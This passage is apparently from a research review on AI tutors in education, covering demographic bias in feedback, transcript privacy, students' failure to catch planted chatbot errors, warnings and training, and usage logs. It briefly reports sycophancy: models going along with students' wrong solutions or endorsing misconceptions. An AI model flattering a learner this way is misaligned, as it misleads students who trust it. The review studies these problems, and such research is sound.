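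Students described as weaker did not always get gentler feedback. When a pupil was described as below academic standards, the feedback was brisk and focused on spelling and grammar. When the same essay was said to be by a high achiever, the feedback suggested ways to develop the argument. Describing the writer as an English language learner raised the share of words typical of feedback for such learners from 4.9% to 8.7%. These words mostly concerned spelling, vocabulary and grammar, and comments on evidence and reasoning became less common.

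The essays were identical, so the differences in feedback came from what the models associated with a group, not from what the pupil had written. Some differences could still be useful, since a language learner may want help with grammar. But students who receive extra praise may feel well treated while missing the criticism that would improve their work. Tan and colleagues note that human teachers show similar biases, including holding back criticism from minority students. They did not give teachers the same essays, so their results do not show whether the models are more or less biased than teachers.

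Most students do not state their race when they start a chat, but a tutor may have their name. When Tan and colleagues used names associated with particular groups, the effects were smaller and less consistent. The essay itself can also reveal something about the writer. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025) swapped words such as "he" and "she" in 600 essays and collected feedback from six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For all six models, changing male words to female ones altered the feedback more than the reverse. Du and colleagues read the feedback and found it more controlling with female cues and more supportive of the writer's own choices with male ones. Explicitly stating the author's gender affected the feedback from only the GPT and Llama models.

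Tutoring conversations also differ with the student's stated background. In *EduFair-Bench*, Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026) had five AI tutors teach mathematics, physics and chemistry to the same simulated student, but varied what they told the tutors about the student's background. They scored the tutors on criteria such as recognising mistakes and giving useful next steps, then compared pairs of conversations about the same question. Their measure, *r*, is 0 when the differences balance out and 1 when they all favour one group. They treated 0.10 as large enough to matter.

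The largest gaps were mainly in physics. The top three were 0.28 for first language and 0.22 for immigration background, both with a DeepSeek model, and 0.21 for first language with GPT-5 mini. Gaps for gender and family income tended to be smaller. Each figure averages the sizes of several gaps, ignoring their direction, so it does not show which group got better teaching. Chance alone would also push it somewhat above zero. A language model played the student, and real students may react differently. Zhao and colleagues found no simple link between how capable a tutor was and how fair it was, so more capable models alone may not remove the gaps.

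The evidence on dialect comes from research outside tutoring. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models on real social media posts and found that the models tended to favour standard American English. It also cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful. A student who turns to an AI tutor to avoid being judged could still feel judged if it keeps correcting their dialect.

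### Who can read the conversation

Someone who reads a student's conversation with a chatbot could think less of the student, even though the chatbot cannot. Users of the Cogniti platform have found that teachers may be able to read what students ask a course tutor. Transcripts can also reach people outside the course. For *EduWild*, Liu and colleagues exported complete conversations with the time of each message. The students had consented to research use and had opened the chatbots through anonymous links. The researchers replaced personal information with placeholders, but they warn that the content of a conversation or details of the course could still identify someone indirectly.

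Providers also use data from conversations. OpenAI said in its account of the GPT-4o update that it used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in training and looked at usage patterns when deciding whether to release a model. A student who rates a reply may therefore affect how later versions respond to other students.

An anonymous link, a school account and a personal ChatGPT account can offer different levels of privacy. Before asking something embarrassing, a student needs to know who can read the transcript, how long the provider keeps it and what kind of message alerts an adult. A school may have good reason to want an alert when a student mentions self-harm, but students who learn only afterwards that someone was reading their messages may stop asking the chatbot questions.

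## Whether students notice when an AI tutor is wrong

The transcript of an ordinary tutoring conversation usually doesn't show whether a student who received a wrong answer checked it, already knew better or simply believed it. To find out, researchers write some wrong answers in advance, mix them with correct ones and count how often students follow the wrong ones. They can also compare these students with others who received no errors.

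Errors planted in a chatbot's replies have to be believable. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), students set up their own chatbots, and a separate AI model graded each set-up for clarity and coherence. If the grade was low, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be wrong but kept them fluent and in the same style. Nothing on the screen showed this. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) used errors modelled on those that language models really make, such as invented or outdated information. People who rarely accepted the errors tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently after verifying a reply. Those who often accepted them kept returning to the chatbot's replies throughout the task.

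### Learners with a textbook and a reason to check

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) is the university's account of a study by Li, Song and colleagues, *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025). In the study, 177 college students and adult learners studied introductory statistics with a chatbot that the researchers had programmed to make specific factual errors. They had a better chance of catching errors than most students have, because they had an online textbook and could search the web. They could report a problem with a button under every reply, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage them to use it. Even so, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error.

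Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but their scores on the practice problems suggest that most didn't notice. Learners who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30%, while those whose chatbot made none averaged 60% to 66% on the same problems. The study was quasi-experimental, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences would have to be very large to explain a gap of at least 30 points.

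Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief that they could do the work. Students might blame themselves for the tutor's mistakes. If so, those who chose the tutor because it did not make them feel stupid could still end up feeling less able.

Many learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with what they already knew. That works for experts, but beginners may lack the relevant knowledge or hold the same misconception the chatbot is repeating. Others assumed the chatbot knew better, partly because it sounded confident. Learners who trusted it less were more likely to report its errors correctly.

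People with little experience of chatbots and people whose first language was not English were less likely to report errors. Errors reduced practice scores most among women and among learners who knew little statistics beforehand. These comparisons divide 177 people into smaller groups, so the differences are uncertain. If the language difference is real, international students who use chatbots to avoid bothering people with repeated questions may also be less likely to catch a wrong answer.

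Tiffany Li, who led the study, told Stevens News that teachers might wait to introduce a chatbot until students have learned the basics. The programming students who compared ChatGPT with a human tutor preferred roughly the opposite, taking elementary questions to ChatGPT and new topics to people. Li and colleagues' experiment shows what can happen when a chatbot gets elementary material wrong, but it doesn't measure how often chatbots make such mistakes.

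### Accepting nearly all the advice

In Pitts and colleagues' experiment with Python programs, the 432 undergraduates accepted 86.03% of the misleading recommendations on average and rejected only 2.37% of the correct ones. Using the formula for appropriate reliance given earlier, an average student therefore accepted about 7.81 of the eight correct recommendations and rejected about 0.84 of the six misleading ones:

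(8 × 0.9763 + 6 × 0.1397) / 14 ≈ 0.618

Appropriate reliance was thus about 62%, only slightly above the 57% that a student would score by accepting all the advice. Students rejected misleading advice about six times as often as correct advice, but this judgement gained them less than one extra problem out of 14.

Students who trusted the chatbot more tended to rely on it less appropriately (a correlation of −0.42). Differences in trust accounted statistically for about 17% of the differences in appropriate reliance. Each extra point on the seven-point trust scale was associated with a score 3.65 percentage points lower, or about half a problem.

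Pitts and colleagues measured trust after the task, when students had already caught the errors or missed them. Students who had spotted bad recommendations had good reason to call the chatbot unreliable, while those who had spotted none would have thought it was accurate. The correlation could therefore arise entirely because catching errors lowers trust, so it doesn't show that trust made students careless.

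In an earlier pilot, reported in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025) measured trust in 50 students before and after a similar task. General trust in AI beforehand did not significantly predict overreliance, but trust in the chatbot afterwards correlated with it at 0.44. The researchers suggest a "false-confidence loop", in which each error a student accepts without noticing leaves them more satisfied and so more trusting. The pilot fits this idea but is weak evidence for it. With 50 students, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate correlation with earlier trust, and the two questionnaires asked about different things. Measuring trust several times during the task would be a better test.

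The negative correlation also depends on how often the chatbot was wrong. Students rarely rejected correct advice, so appropriate reliance in this task mainly measured how much misleading advice they rejected. If a tutor were nearly always right, a suspicious student who rejected good advice could easily score lower than a trusting one.

In Pitts and colleagues' larger study, AI literacy, meaning knowledge of how AI works and where it fails, had almost no overall relationship with appropriate reliance (a correlation of 0.03). Students who rated their AI literacy higher trusted the chatbot slightly more. AI literacy seemed to help only students who were already wary. Among students whose trust was one standard deviation below average, the published model predicts that those with high AI literacy would score about 4 percentage points above those with low AI literacy. This advantage disappears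 among students whose trust was one standard deviation above average.

One explanation is that students use what they know about AI only when something makes them doubt an answer. But the students rated their own AI literacy, and people who overrate their knowledge may also trust too quickly. Pitts and colleagues tested four characteristics this way. The *p*-value for AI literacy was 0.014, which would just miss the 0.0125 threshold that Vu and colleagues used for four tests, so the result needs to be replicated.

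In the pilot, students who rated their programming knowledge higher relied on the chatbot more appropriately (a correlation of 0.37), but the larger study did not repeat this result (−0.04). This does not necessarily contradict Li and colleagues' finding that errors did more harm to learners with less prior knowledge, because a student's self-rating may be a poor guide to whether they can trace a particular loop.

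### Wrong explanations in medical training

Medical students are useful for studying this problem because their exam questions have agreed answers and their mistakes could eventually matter to patients. In a randomised trial, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, divided 111 students who had not yet begun their main clinical training into three equal groups. All answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group received no explanations, another received correct AI-generated explanations, and the last received plausible but misleading ones. Solan (2026), in a news report on the trial, gives these results:

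| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

The misleading explanations steered students towards particular mistakes. Students who saw them answered wrongly 91% of the time, and 70% of those wrong answers matched the option the explanation promoted. They therefore chose the promoted option about 64% of the time, rising to 82% on the most persuasive questions. Without explanations, students chose it about 20% of the time.

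Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who received correct explanations were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but those who received misleading ones were about equally confident either way, so they could not have used their doubts to decide which answers to check.

The questions were probably far too hard for these students. If each had five options, as is common in such exams, guessing would score 20%, almost exactly what the students scored without help. The trial is therefore a good test of learners who cannot judge an answer for themselves, but a poor guide to how students would do when revising familiar material. Oddly, the students readily followed misleading explanations but gained almost nothing from correct ones, perhaps because the correct explanations pointed less clearly to one option.

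Other experiments found larger benefits from correct explanations. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnostic decisions with an AI that was wrong 27% of the time. Adding explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Weighted by how often each happened, the explanations improved accuracy overall:

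0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 percentage points

If those two effects stayed the same, explanations would do more harm than good only if the AI were wrong more than about 56% of the time. But their average benefit would not help students work out which explanations to reject. Khanna and colleagues found that when the AI explained itself, students treated it as about 15 points more accurate than it was.

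Real expertise seems to help more. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which wrong AI explanations reduced laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady. Students fall between the two. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) found in a pilot that medical students benefited most from AI where their own diagnoses were weakest, but did not reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful one. The students who have the most to gain from a tutor's answer may therefore be the least able to check it.

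### How students say they spot errors

Language models sometimes state false or invented information fluently and confidently, which researchers and students call hallucination. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (Shoufan and Esmaeil, 2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 to describe examples and explain how they recognised them. False or non-existent sources were the most common problem, making up nearly a quarter of the comments about particular kinds of error, followed by invented facts. One student asked for a scientist's biography and received dates and achievements that turned out to be partly made up.

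Students catch these errors most easily because they can look up a citation or a date. Shoufan and Esmaeil therefore suspect that students' reports reflect which errors they notice more than which errors are common. Students might not remember a flawed argument as a hallucination if it contained no false names or dates.

Just over half of the useful comments about detection described judging an answer by impression, such as noticing that it seemed illogical, too general or unrelated to the question. The other 46% described checking the answer. Most of these students compared it with lecture slides, books or other sources, or ran the code. In about three in ten of the checking comments, students went back to the same chatbot to ask the question again, request a source or ask how confident it was. Asking again can expose a guess if the answer changes, but a model can also repeat the same mistake.

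Students also described sycophancy. One said the model would go along with a student's wrong solution because "it doesn't want to prove you wrong". When a tutor does this, students can't reliably find out who is right by arguing with it.

Many students knew that language models predict likely words from patterns in their training data. Others pictured a database that the model searches, making up an answer only when it finds nothing. This belief could lead them to trust answers on common topics too much, because they might assume the database covers those topics. Even students who knew that wrong answers can be convincing often judged an answer by whether it sounded right.

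Students who notice an error may also be unable to fix it. Rahe and Maalej (2025), in *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?*, gave 37 beginners an exercise that GPT-3.5 could not solve directly. Students had to find a flaw in a program and write code that would trigger a particular error message. Of the 23 who chose to use the chatbot, most eventually asked it for a complete solution. When the code failed, students often pasted the failure message back into the chatbot, submitted its next attempt and failed again. They could see the answer was wrong but did not understand the program well enough to do more than ask for another. Current models would solve this exercise easily, so students would get stuck this way only on harder problems.

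### Warnings, training and changes to the chatbot

Chatbots often carry a notice that they can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested such a notice on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, then read advice attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other diagnosis. Students changed their answers 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. However, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out that the warning halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

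These students followed the chatbot far less than those in Pitts and colleagues' study. They had more training in their subject, the cases were ambiguous, and they had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. Pitts and colleagues suggest that tutors ask for an answer first, which would give students something to compare with the chatbot's reply. The comparison between the two studies is encouraging, but they differed in too many other ways to attribute the result to students answering first.

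Warning younger pupils that an AI tutor could make mistakes did change their behaviour. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, report a classroom experiment in Tokyo in autumn 2025 with 252 pupils aged 12 and 13. The pupils solved simultaneous equations with hints from Maddox, a cartoon fox. The researchers had written the hints in advance, and none contained an error. Some pupils read that Maddox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about his guidance. The others read only that they should pay attention to his messages.

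Pupils warned that Maddox might be wrong requested an average of 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others, a statistically significant difference. The two groups made about as many errors and took about as long. Nagashima and colleagues suggest that the warned pupils may have wanted further hints to check earlier ones, or that the warning made them less sure of themselves. Some may have clicked through the hints to reach an answer. Many pupils missed the final test because classes were cancelled, so the researchers could not report whether the extra hints helped anyone learn. Because Maddox was never wrong, the experiment could not show whether a warning helps pupils catch mistakes.

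Too much suspicion can also be harmful. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly assigned some high school seniors to read a text about how ChatGPT works and where it fails. The students then solved mathematical puzzles with advice that was wrong half the time. They adopted 52.1% of the wrong suggestions, and the text did not significantly reduce this. It did make students reject more of the correct advice. In the image-classification experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, urging people to be sceptical also tended to worsen their performance.

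General warnings fail in this way because they apply equally to every answer. A student who becomes less willing to accept the tutor's answers will reject some good advice along with some errors. To do better overall, the student needs help distinguishing good advice from errors.

Practice at checking answers may provide some of that help. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models produce wrong answers, and practised judging whether a reply met their goal and asking again if it did not. Two days later they solved six science problems, mostly with GPT-4o mini. The researchers suggested a question to ask the chatbot for each problem, and half of these questions left out important information.

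When pupils accepted one of the vague questions, those who had attended the workshop followed up 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for those who had not. They were also better at judging whether replies were correct, and their final answers were modestly better. These results cover 116 pupils and exclude 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may have differed from the start. The poor replies also came from vague questions, and pupils may find an incomplete answer easier to spot than a complete, confidently worded but false one.

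Developers can also change the chatbot. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two designs in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, perhaps because there was less text to search, but did not lead learners to consult other sources more. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted its wrong answers less often, but the effects on learning were mixed. Some learners may have stopped using the chatbot without putting the same effort into another source. Like a general warning, constant uncertainty does not show learners which answers are doubtful.

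Adding an AI-written explanation can make matters worse, as it did in the medical experiments when the AI was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied general users checking AI answers about documents. People relied on the answers more and were worse at detecting errors when they had an AI explanation than when they had only the original document. They relied on the answers less when the system showed them relevant extracts instead of an explanation. This suggests that a course-specific tutor should show students the passage from the lecture notes behind an answer, although students who cannot understand it would gain little.

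Paying people to be careful has not stopped them from missing AI errors either. Learners in Li and colleagues' 2025 study received a bonus for reporting errors and still missed most of them. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports an experiment in which general users answered questions with a model that usually got them wrong. Financial incentives raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% that people achieved without AI. For extra effort to help, people need to know when and how to check the AI's answers.

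### When the tutor is nearly always right

One objection to these experiments is that real AI tutors are wrong much less often. Pitts and colleagues' chatbot gave misleading advice on 43% of problems, Puppart and Aru's did so on half, and the misled group in Teng and colleagues' study never saw a correct explanation. By contrast, human tutors found an error in only about one in 720 of the messages LearnLM drafted for mathematics lessons. Checking every message from such a tutor would take a student a lot of time for very little benefit. Many of the students who accepted planted errors may have been following a habit of not checking that serves them well with the chatbots they normally use.

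*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025), a field study, analysed students' conversations with ChatGPT while they attempted quiz problems and concluded that they did not over-rely on AI. Students followed incorrect advice to a wrong answer in only 13 of about 315 attempts, but ignored correct advice and got the answer wrong in 46. The 13 cases are 4% of all attempts, including those where ChatGPT was right, so this figure is not comparable with the 86% of misleading recommendations that students accepted in Pitts and colleagues' study. It may owe more to ChatGPT being wrong infrequently than to students catching its mistakes, since students rejected incorrect advice and found the right answer themselves in only nine attempts.

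People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, according to decades of research on people who monitor machines, which *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises. They miss more the longer they watch, and they check a system less as it becomes more reliable. In experiments that *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people with no aid. The people studied were mostly operators of equipment such as aircraft systems, whose job was to watch for failures, so students may behave differently.

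An experiment on mathematics feedback provides weak evidence that students also find occasional errors harder to handle than constant ones. *When LLMs Hallucinate* (Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to AI feedback that was always correct, wrong half the time or always wrong, or to no feedback. Learners gained significantly more from feedback that was always correct than from no feedback, and the same was true of feedback that was always wrong. Those given constant errors spent longer on the task and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that they noticed the mistakes and thought harder. The study's summary reports no such gain for feedback that was wrong half the time, but one non-significant result does not show that the mixed feedback was worse. Current AI tutors also make errors far less than half the time.

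A tutor that is rarely wrong can mislead students less than a less accurate one, even if they catch none of its errors. A student who accepts every error would accept about 1.4 per 1,000 messages from a tutor that is wrong once in 720. At the rates in Pitts and colleagues' experiment, a student would accept about 370 errors per 1,000 recommendations. Improving a tutor's accuracy may therefore protect students more than teaching them to catch its mistakes.

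*Transparent systems, opaque results* adds that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but tend to depend on it less than its reliability warrants. High trust in a good tutor may therefore be reasonable, and some students may trust it too little.

An average error rate does not show whether errors are concentrated in a few tasks. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examined AI feedback on a practice statistics exam. Most tasks with any faulty feedback had between one and five cases, but two tasks had more than 30 each. One common error was to assume the wrong scale for a variable in a regression. A student could find the tutor reliable for weeks and then reach one of these topics with no reason to be more careful. Comparing notes with classmates might not help, because many could have received the same mistake.

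AI tutors are also more likely to make errors when a student defends a misconception. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 endorsed the misconception, or were unclear about whether it was wrong, in about 14% of their replies. Students probably find these errors the hardest to notice, because learners in Li and colleagues' study tended to check the chatbot's answers only when it contradicted them.

### Whether feeling unjudged makes students less careful

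These experiments show that students often miss errors and that those who miss more report higher trust. None of them varied whether students felt judged, so they cannot show whether students trust a tutor more, or check it less, because it feels non-judgemental. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* lists the lower social risk of asking among the reasons people rely on language models, but does not test it separately.

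The closest study of this question is *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which examines how a chatbot's warmth and its users' characteristics affect how much they rely on it when searching for information. Warmth overlaps with being non-judgemental, but a reserved tutor can still avoid making students feel stupid, and a very effusive one can seem condescending. People searching for information also usually want only the answer, while a student has to understand it.

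Vu and colleagues varied whether students thought their tutor was a person or an AI. This comes close to varying how judged students felt, because some felt more pressure with the person. Students noticed a real or apparent mistake by the tutor in five instances under each label. Students who saw a mistake rated the tutor lower, but they usually explained it away, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected it. They reacted similarly under both labels, but ten instances are far too few to rule out a difference. The count also leaves out any mistakes that students missed.

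A direct test would give every student the same tutor with the same planted errors. Researchers could tell some students that their questions were private and others that a teacher would read them, then count how many errors each group accepted. Either group might catch more. Students who feel at ease might stop checking the tutor's answers, but they might also be more willing to type "I still don't see why", which could expose the mistake.

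## What usage records show about reliance

Students do not always describe their own use of AI accurately. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, 16 of 309 students said they had never used their course's AI tutor, although the researchers had records of their conversations with it. Hak and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they recorded the screens of 14 beginners writing programs. Several students described chatbots as a last resort, but most turned to one immediately after an error message. Six said they used a debugger, a tool for finding faults in a program, but none used one during the study.

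Usage records, or logs, capture each message as the student sends it. They show when students ask for help, what they ask for and sometimes whether they tried the problem first. But logs miss anything that happens elsewhere, such as an hour of work on paper or a question to a friend.

### What students asked a cybersecurity tutor

The most detailed records come from a 15-week cybersecurity course at Arizona State University in spring 2025. Students solved challenges by finding a piece of text hidden in a computer system, often by exploiting a security flaw. These challenges made up 80% of the grade. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and had instructions to guide students with questions. It had access to the student's latest saved file and recent commands, but not to the solutions. The 309 participants, out of 720 enrolled students, sent it 142,526 messages, a median of 353 each.

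Two researchers labelled 4,000 messages by hand to settle on a set of categories, then used GPT-5.2 to label all of them:

| What the student was doing | Share of messages |
|---|---:|
| Checking or fixing their work | 34.7% |
| Pasting code or reporting what they saw | 21.8% |
| Asking how to carry out a step, or for code | 17.2% |
| Asking for direction or saying they were stuck | 13.3% |
| Asking about a concept or the challenge itself | 7.8% |
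| Asking for the full solution | 3.5% |
| Anything else | 1.7% |

The 3.5% makes direct requests for solutions sound rarer than they were. It amounts to about 16 requests per student over the semester, and about 19% of conversations with four or more messages contained at least one. The researchers counted pasted challenge descriptions as requests for direction, though some of these students probably hoped for a solution. Counting every request for direction as a request for a solution would raise the share to about 10%.

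Students also knew that researchers would analyse their conversations, and they soon learned that the tutor resisted giving solutions. Some may have asked ChatGPT for solutions instead. The course rules forbade this, but the researchers could not check whether students complied.

### Short, reactive and proactive conversations

The researchers treated everything a student wrote to the tutor about one challenge as a single conversation. They classed conversations of three messages or fewer as short, and just over half (53.7%) were. A typical short conversation had one purpose, such as fixing a bug or finding out how to write a command.

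The researchers sorted the 11,692 longer conversations with a mixture hidden Markov model. A hidden Markov model represents a student as moving between unseen states, such as being lost or testing an idea. It estimates which kinds of message each state tends to produce and how likely the student is to move from one state to another. The mixture version also sorts the conversations into groups, each with its own states and probabilities of moving between them. The researchers tried two to four groups with two to six states each. Two groups with five states each gave the best balance between fit to the data, simplicity and clear separation of the groups.

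They named the groups reactive (51.4% of the longer conversations) and proactive (48.6%). About half of the reactive conversations began with the student stuck and looking for direction. Students then tended to fall into loops of pasting code or errors and asking the tutor what was wrong. In some of these states, the chance of staying put after each message was at least 93%. If a conversation went on long enough, a student would therefore stay in such a state for an average of at least:

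1 / (1 − 0.93) ≈ 14 messages

Proactive conversations usually began with a more specific question, and students moved between checking their work, writing code and trying to understand it. One student worked out that an extra line break was making a password fail, then asked how to put the password into a file.

The same student could have both kinds of conversation, so the styles do not divide students into two types. The styles also overlap, and for about a quarter of the longer conversations, the model assigned a probability of less than 70% to the more likely group.

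Constant availability helps a student who has forgotten a command and continues working once they have it, but it also lets students keep asking for the answer. One student requested the solution to a cryptography challenge six times, until the tutor had revealed enough to solve it. Another spent 13 messages debugging before asking, "can you just give me the answer?" Students asked for a solution more than once in 10.9% of reactive conversations, compared with 1.8% of proactive ones. Many would probably have been too embarrassed to keep asking a teaching assistant.

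The tutor usually kept to its instructions. Its last reply gave a solution in 14.5% of a sample of 379 conversations. The researchers think this figure slightly overstates how often it gave solutions, because students tend to leave once they have one.

### Whether focused questions lead to success

Students completed the challenge in 94.6% of short conversations, 90.7% of proactive ones and 87.5% of reactive ones. The rate was highest in short conversations probably because students with a small problem had little to ask. The gap between proactive and reactive conversations grew from less than one percentage point in the introductory module on Linux commands to 14.3 points in the most advanced module, which covered attacks that corrupt a program's memory.

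That growth is less striking than it looks, because students completed about 99% of the challenges they discussed with the tutor in the first module, which left almost no room for a gap. A fairer comparison uses the odds of completion, meaning the chance of completing a challenge divided by the chance of not completing it. Adjusted for differences between students, the odds were 1.54 times as high in proactive conversations as in reactive ones in the first module, and 1.62 times as high in the last. The difference was not statistically significant in any single module, but it was significant when averaged over all nine, with odds 1.27 times as high.

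Stronger students might prefer the proactive style, so the researchers compared students with one another and also compared each student's proactive conversations with their own reactive ones. Students who were proactive in half of their longer conversations were about 3.1 percentage points more likely to complete a challenge than those who were proactive in a quarter. A given student was only about 1.3 points more likely to complete a challenge in a proactive conversation than in a reactive one.

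Even the second comparison cannot show that focused questions cause success. Students who already half understand a challenge can more easily ask a focused question about it, and they are more likely to complete it anyway. Failure may also lead to the reactive style, because students who cannot solve a challenge have more errors to paste. To separate these explanations, researchers could train randomly chosen students to ask focused questions. They would also need to test what students can do without the tutor, since students may complete a challenge with its help without learning how to solve it themselves.

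The share of longer conversations that were reactive fell from 65% in the first module to under half from the fifth onwards. The total number of conversations also fell, from 3,802 in the first module to 922 in the last. Students may have learned to ask better questions, or many of those who were struggling may have stopped asking.

### Why students stopped using the tutor

In the end-of-semester survey, 168 of 293 students said they had stopped using the tutor or used it less. Their most common reason, given by 77, was that it was bad at harder challenges. Another 28 complained of repetitive replies and 20 of wrong or misleading ones. Only ten worried that the tutor was getting in the way of their learning.

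Most students who compared the tutor with human teaching assistants preferred the assistants for explanations, and half rated it worse even at finding bugs. Only 25 students praised its availability in their own words, and eight mentioned lower social barriers. But the question did not ask about either advantage, so other students may have valued them without saying so.

Only 41% of students agreed that they could trust the tutor's information. Students with a larger share of proactive conversations tended to trust it less (a correlation of −0.23). They may have noticed more of its mistakes by asking specific questions, or students who already distrusted it may have done more of the work themselves.

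Some students moved to other language models, including OpenAI's o3. Others turned to people. One became more active on the course's Discord server and found it "much more useful and constructive". Current models are much more capable than GPT-4o, so students today would have less reason to give up on a tutor when the work gets hard.

### When a chatbot gives answers freely

Hak and colleagues gave three programming tasks to students who already used AI for at least some of their programming assignments, and let them use any chatbot. The tasks were to find the largest of several numbers, make a countdown timer and design a game. Students spent about 10% of their time with a chatbot on the first task, which was familiar from class, and nearly 40% on the second, which required something they had probably not learned.

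Eleven of the 14 students asked for a full solution at least once, often before writing any code for the timer or the game. This is a share of students, whereas Arizona State's 3.5% is a share of messages. Hak and colleagues also treated pasting in the whole task as a request for a solution, because chatbots usually respond with a finished program.

They call the resulting pattern "pseudo-apprenticeship". An apprentice first watches an expert, then practises with guidance that the expert gradually withdraws. These students studied the chatbot's solutions but rarely went on to practise. Eight spent an average of about four minutes each trying to understand its code, while the seven who adapted its code spent less than a minute each on the changes. One student admitted copying a solution without knowing what its key command meant.

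Some students who wanted to learn also received finished programs. One asked the chatbot to teach without giving the answer, but it wrote the complete code. Hak and colleagues did not test the students afterwards, so the study cannot show how much they learned from reading solutions.

Larger records suggest that chatbots often give this much help. In *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, Lee and Park (2026) rated 14,637 replies to 203 students in a university AI course on a five-level scale of how directly they helped. More than 95% fell into two levels, explaining and solving. Once Lee and Park accounted for students' earlier achievement and how the students conversed, the level of help added little to predictions of their results on three later exams. However, the study included few replies that gave less help, so this result does not show that the level of help is unimportant.

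In April 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of over 574,000 conversations that university users had with Claude, which Peters (2025) summarises in *Empowering Educators*. Anthropic identified four styles of interaction, each accounting for 23% to 29% of conversations. In two of these styles, which together made up about half of the conversations, users directly sought an answer or a finished piece of work. Tulane University's *How Students Actually Use AI, When No One Is Watching* reports that about 39% of conversations involved creating or improving educational content, and about 34% involved technical explanation and problem solving.

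Students can ask for a direct answer or a finished product without trying to avoid work, for example when they want a definition or ten practice questions. Anthropic could not see whether a student had already tried the problem or what they did with the reply. The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds* adds that the data covered a short period, leaned towards early adopters and may have included university staff. The figures roughly show what people at universities asked Claude in early 2025, but they cannot show how many students relied on it too much.

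### Ignoring a tutor's guiding questions

Even when a tutor withholds the answer, students may not follow its guidance. Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, examined more than 9,000 tutoring conversations from nine collections. They had GPT-5-mini score how far students followed the tutor's lead. A score of 1 means that a student answers the tutor's questions or tries the step it suggests, and −1 means that the student ignores them and sets the direction. Two people who checked a sample agreed with about 79% of the scores. These are the averages for the six collections in which all the students were real people:

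| Conversations | Average score |
|---|---:|
| School pupils with human maths tutors | 0.76 |
| Khan Academy's AI tutor, in examples selected to show effective use | 0.68 |
| University chatbot that guides English writing | 0.36 |
| University chatbot that guides science and engineering study | 0.30 |
| General chatbot for university computing coursework | −0.02 |
| University chatbot that finds maths course materials | −0.07 |

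Neagu and colleagues argue that students can ignore a chatbot "at little interpersonal cost", because nobody is there to think them rude or incapable. If so, the lack of judgement that makes it easier to ask a basic question also makes it easier to ignore the reply. The high score with human tutors fits this explanation. But those tutors taught schoolchildren and began the conversations themselves, while the university students approached a chatbot with their own questions, so the difference may not be due to the presence of a person.

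Students may also have good reasons to ignore a guiding question. Someone who has been stuck for hours may need a direct explanation, and someone who changes the subject may have realised that their confusion lies elsewhere. A low score shows that the student took charge of the conversation, but not whether this helped or harmed their learning. To judge that, researchers would need to know what the student was trying to do and what they had already tried.

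### Students who rarely ask

Other students make little use of an AI tutor. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Pupils who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy during compulsory sessions and could open Khanmigo with one click. In the 2025–26 school year, 96% messaged it at least once. But the median pupil messaged it on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake.

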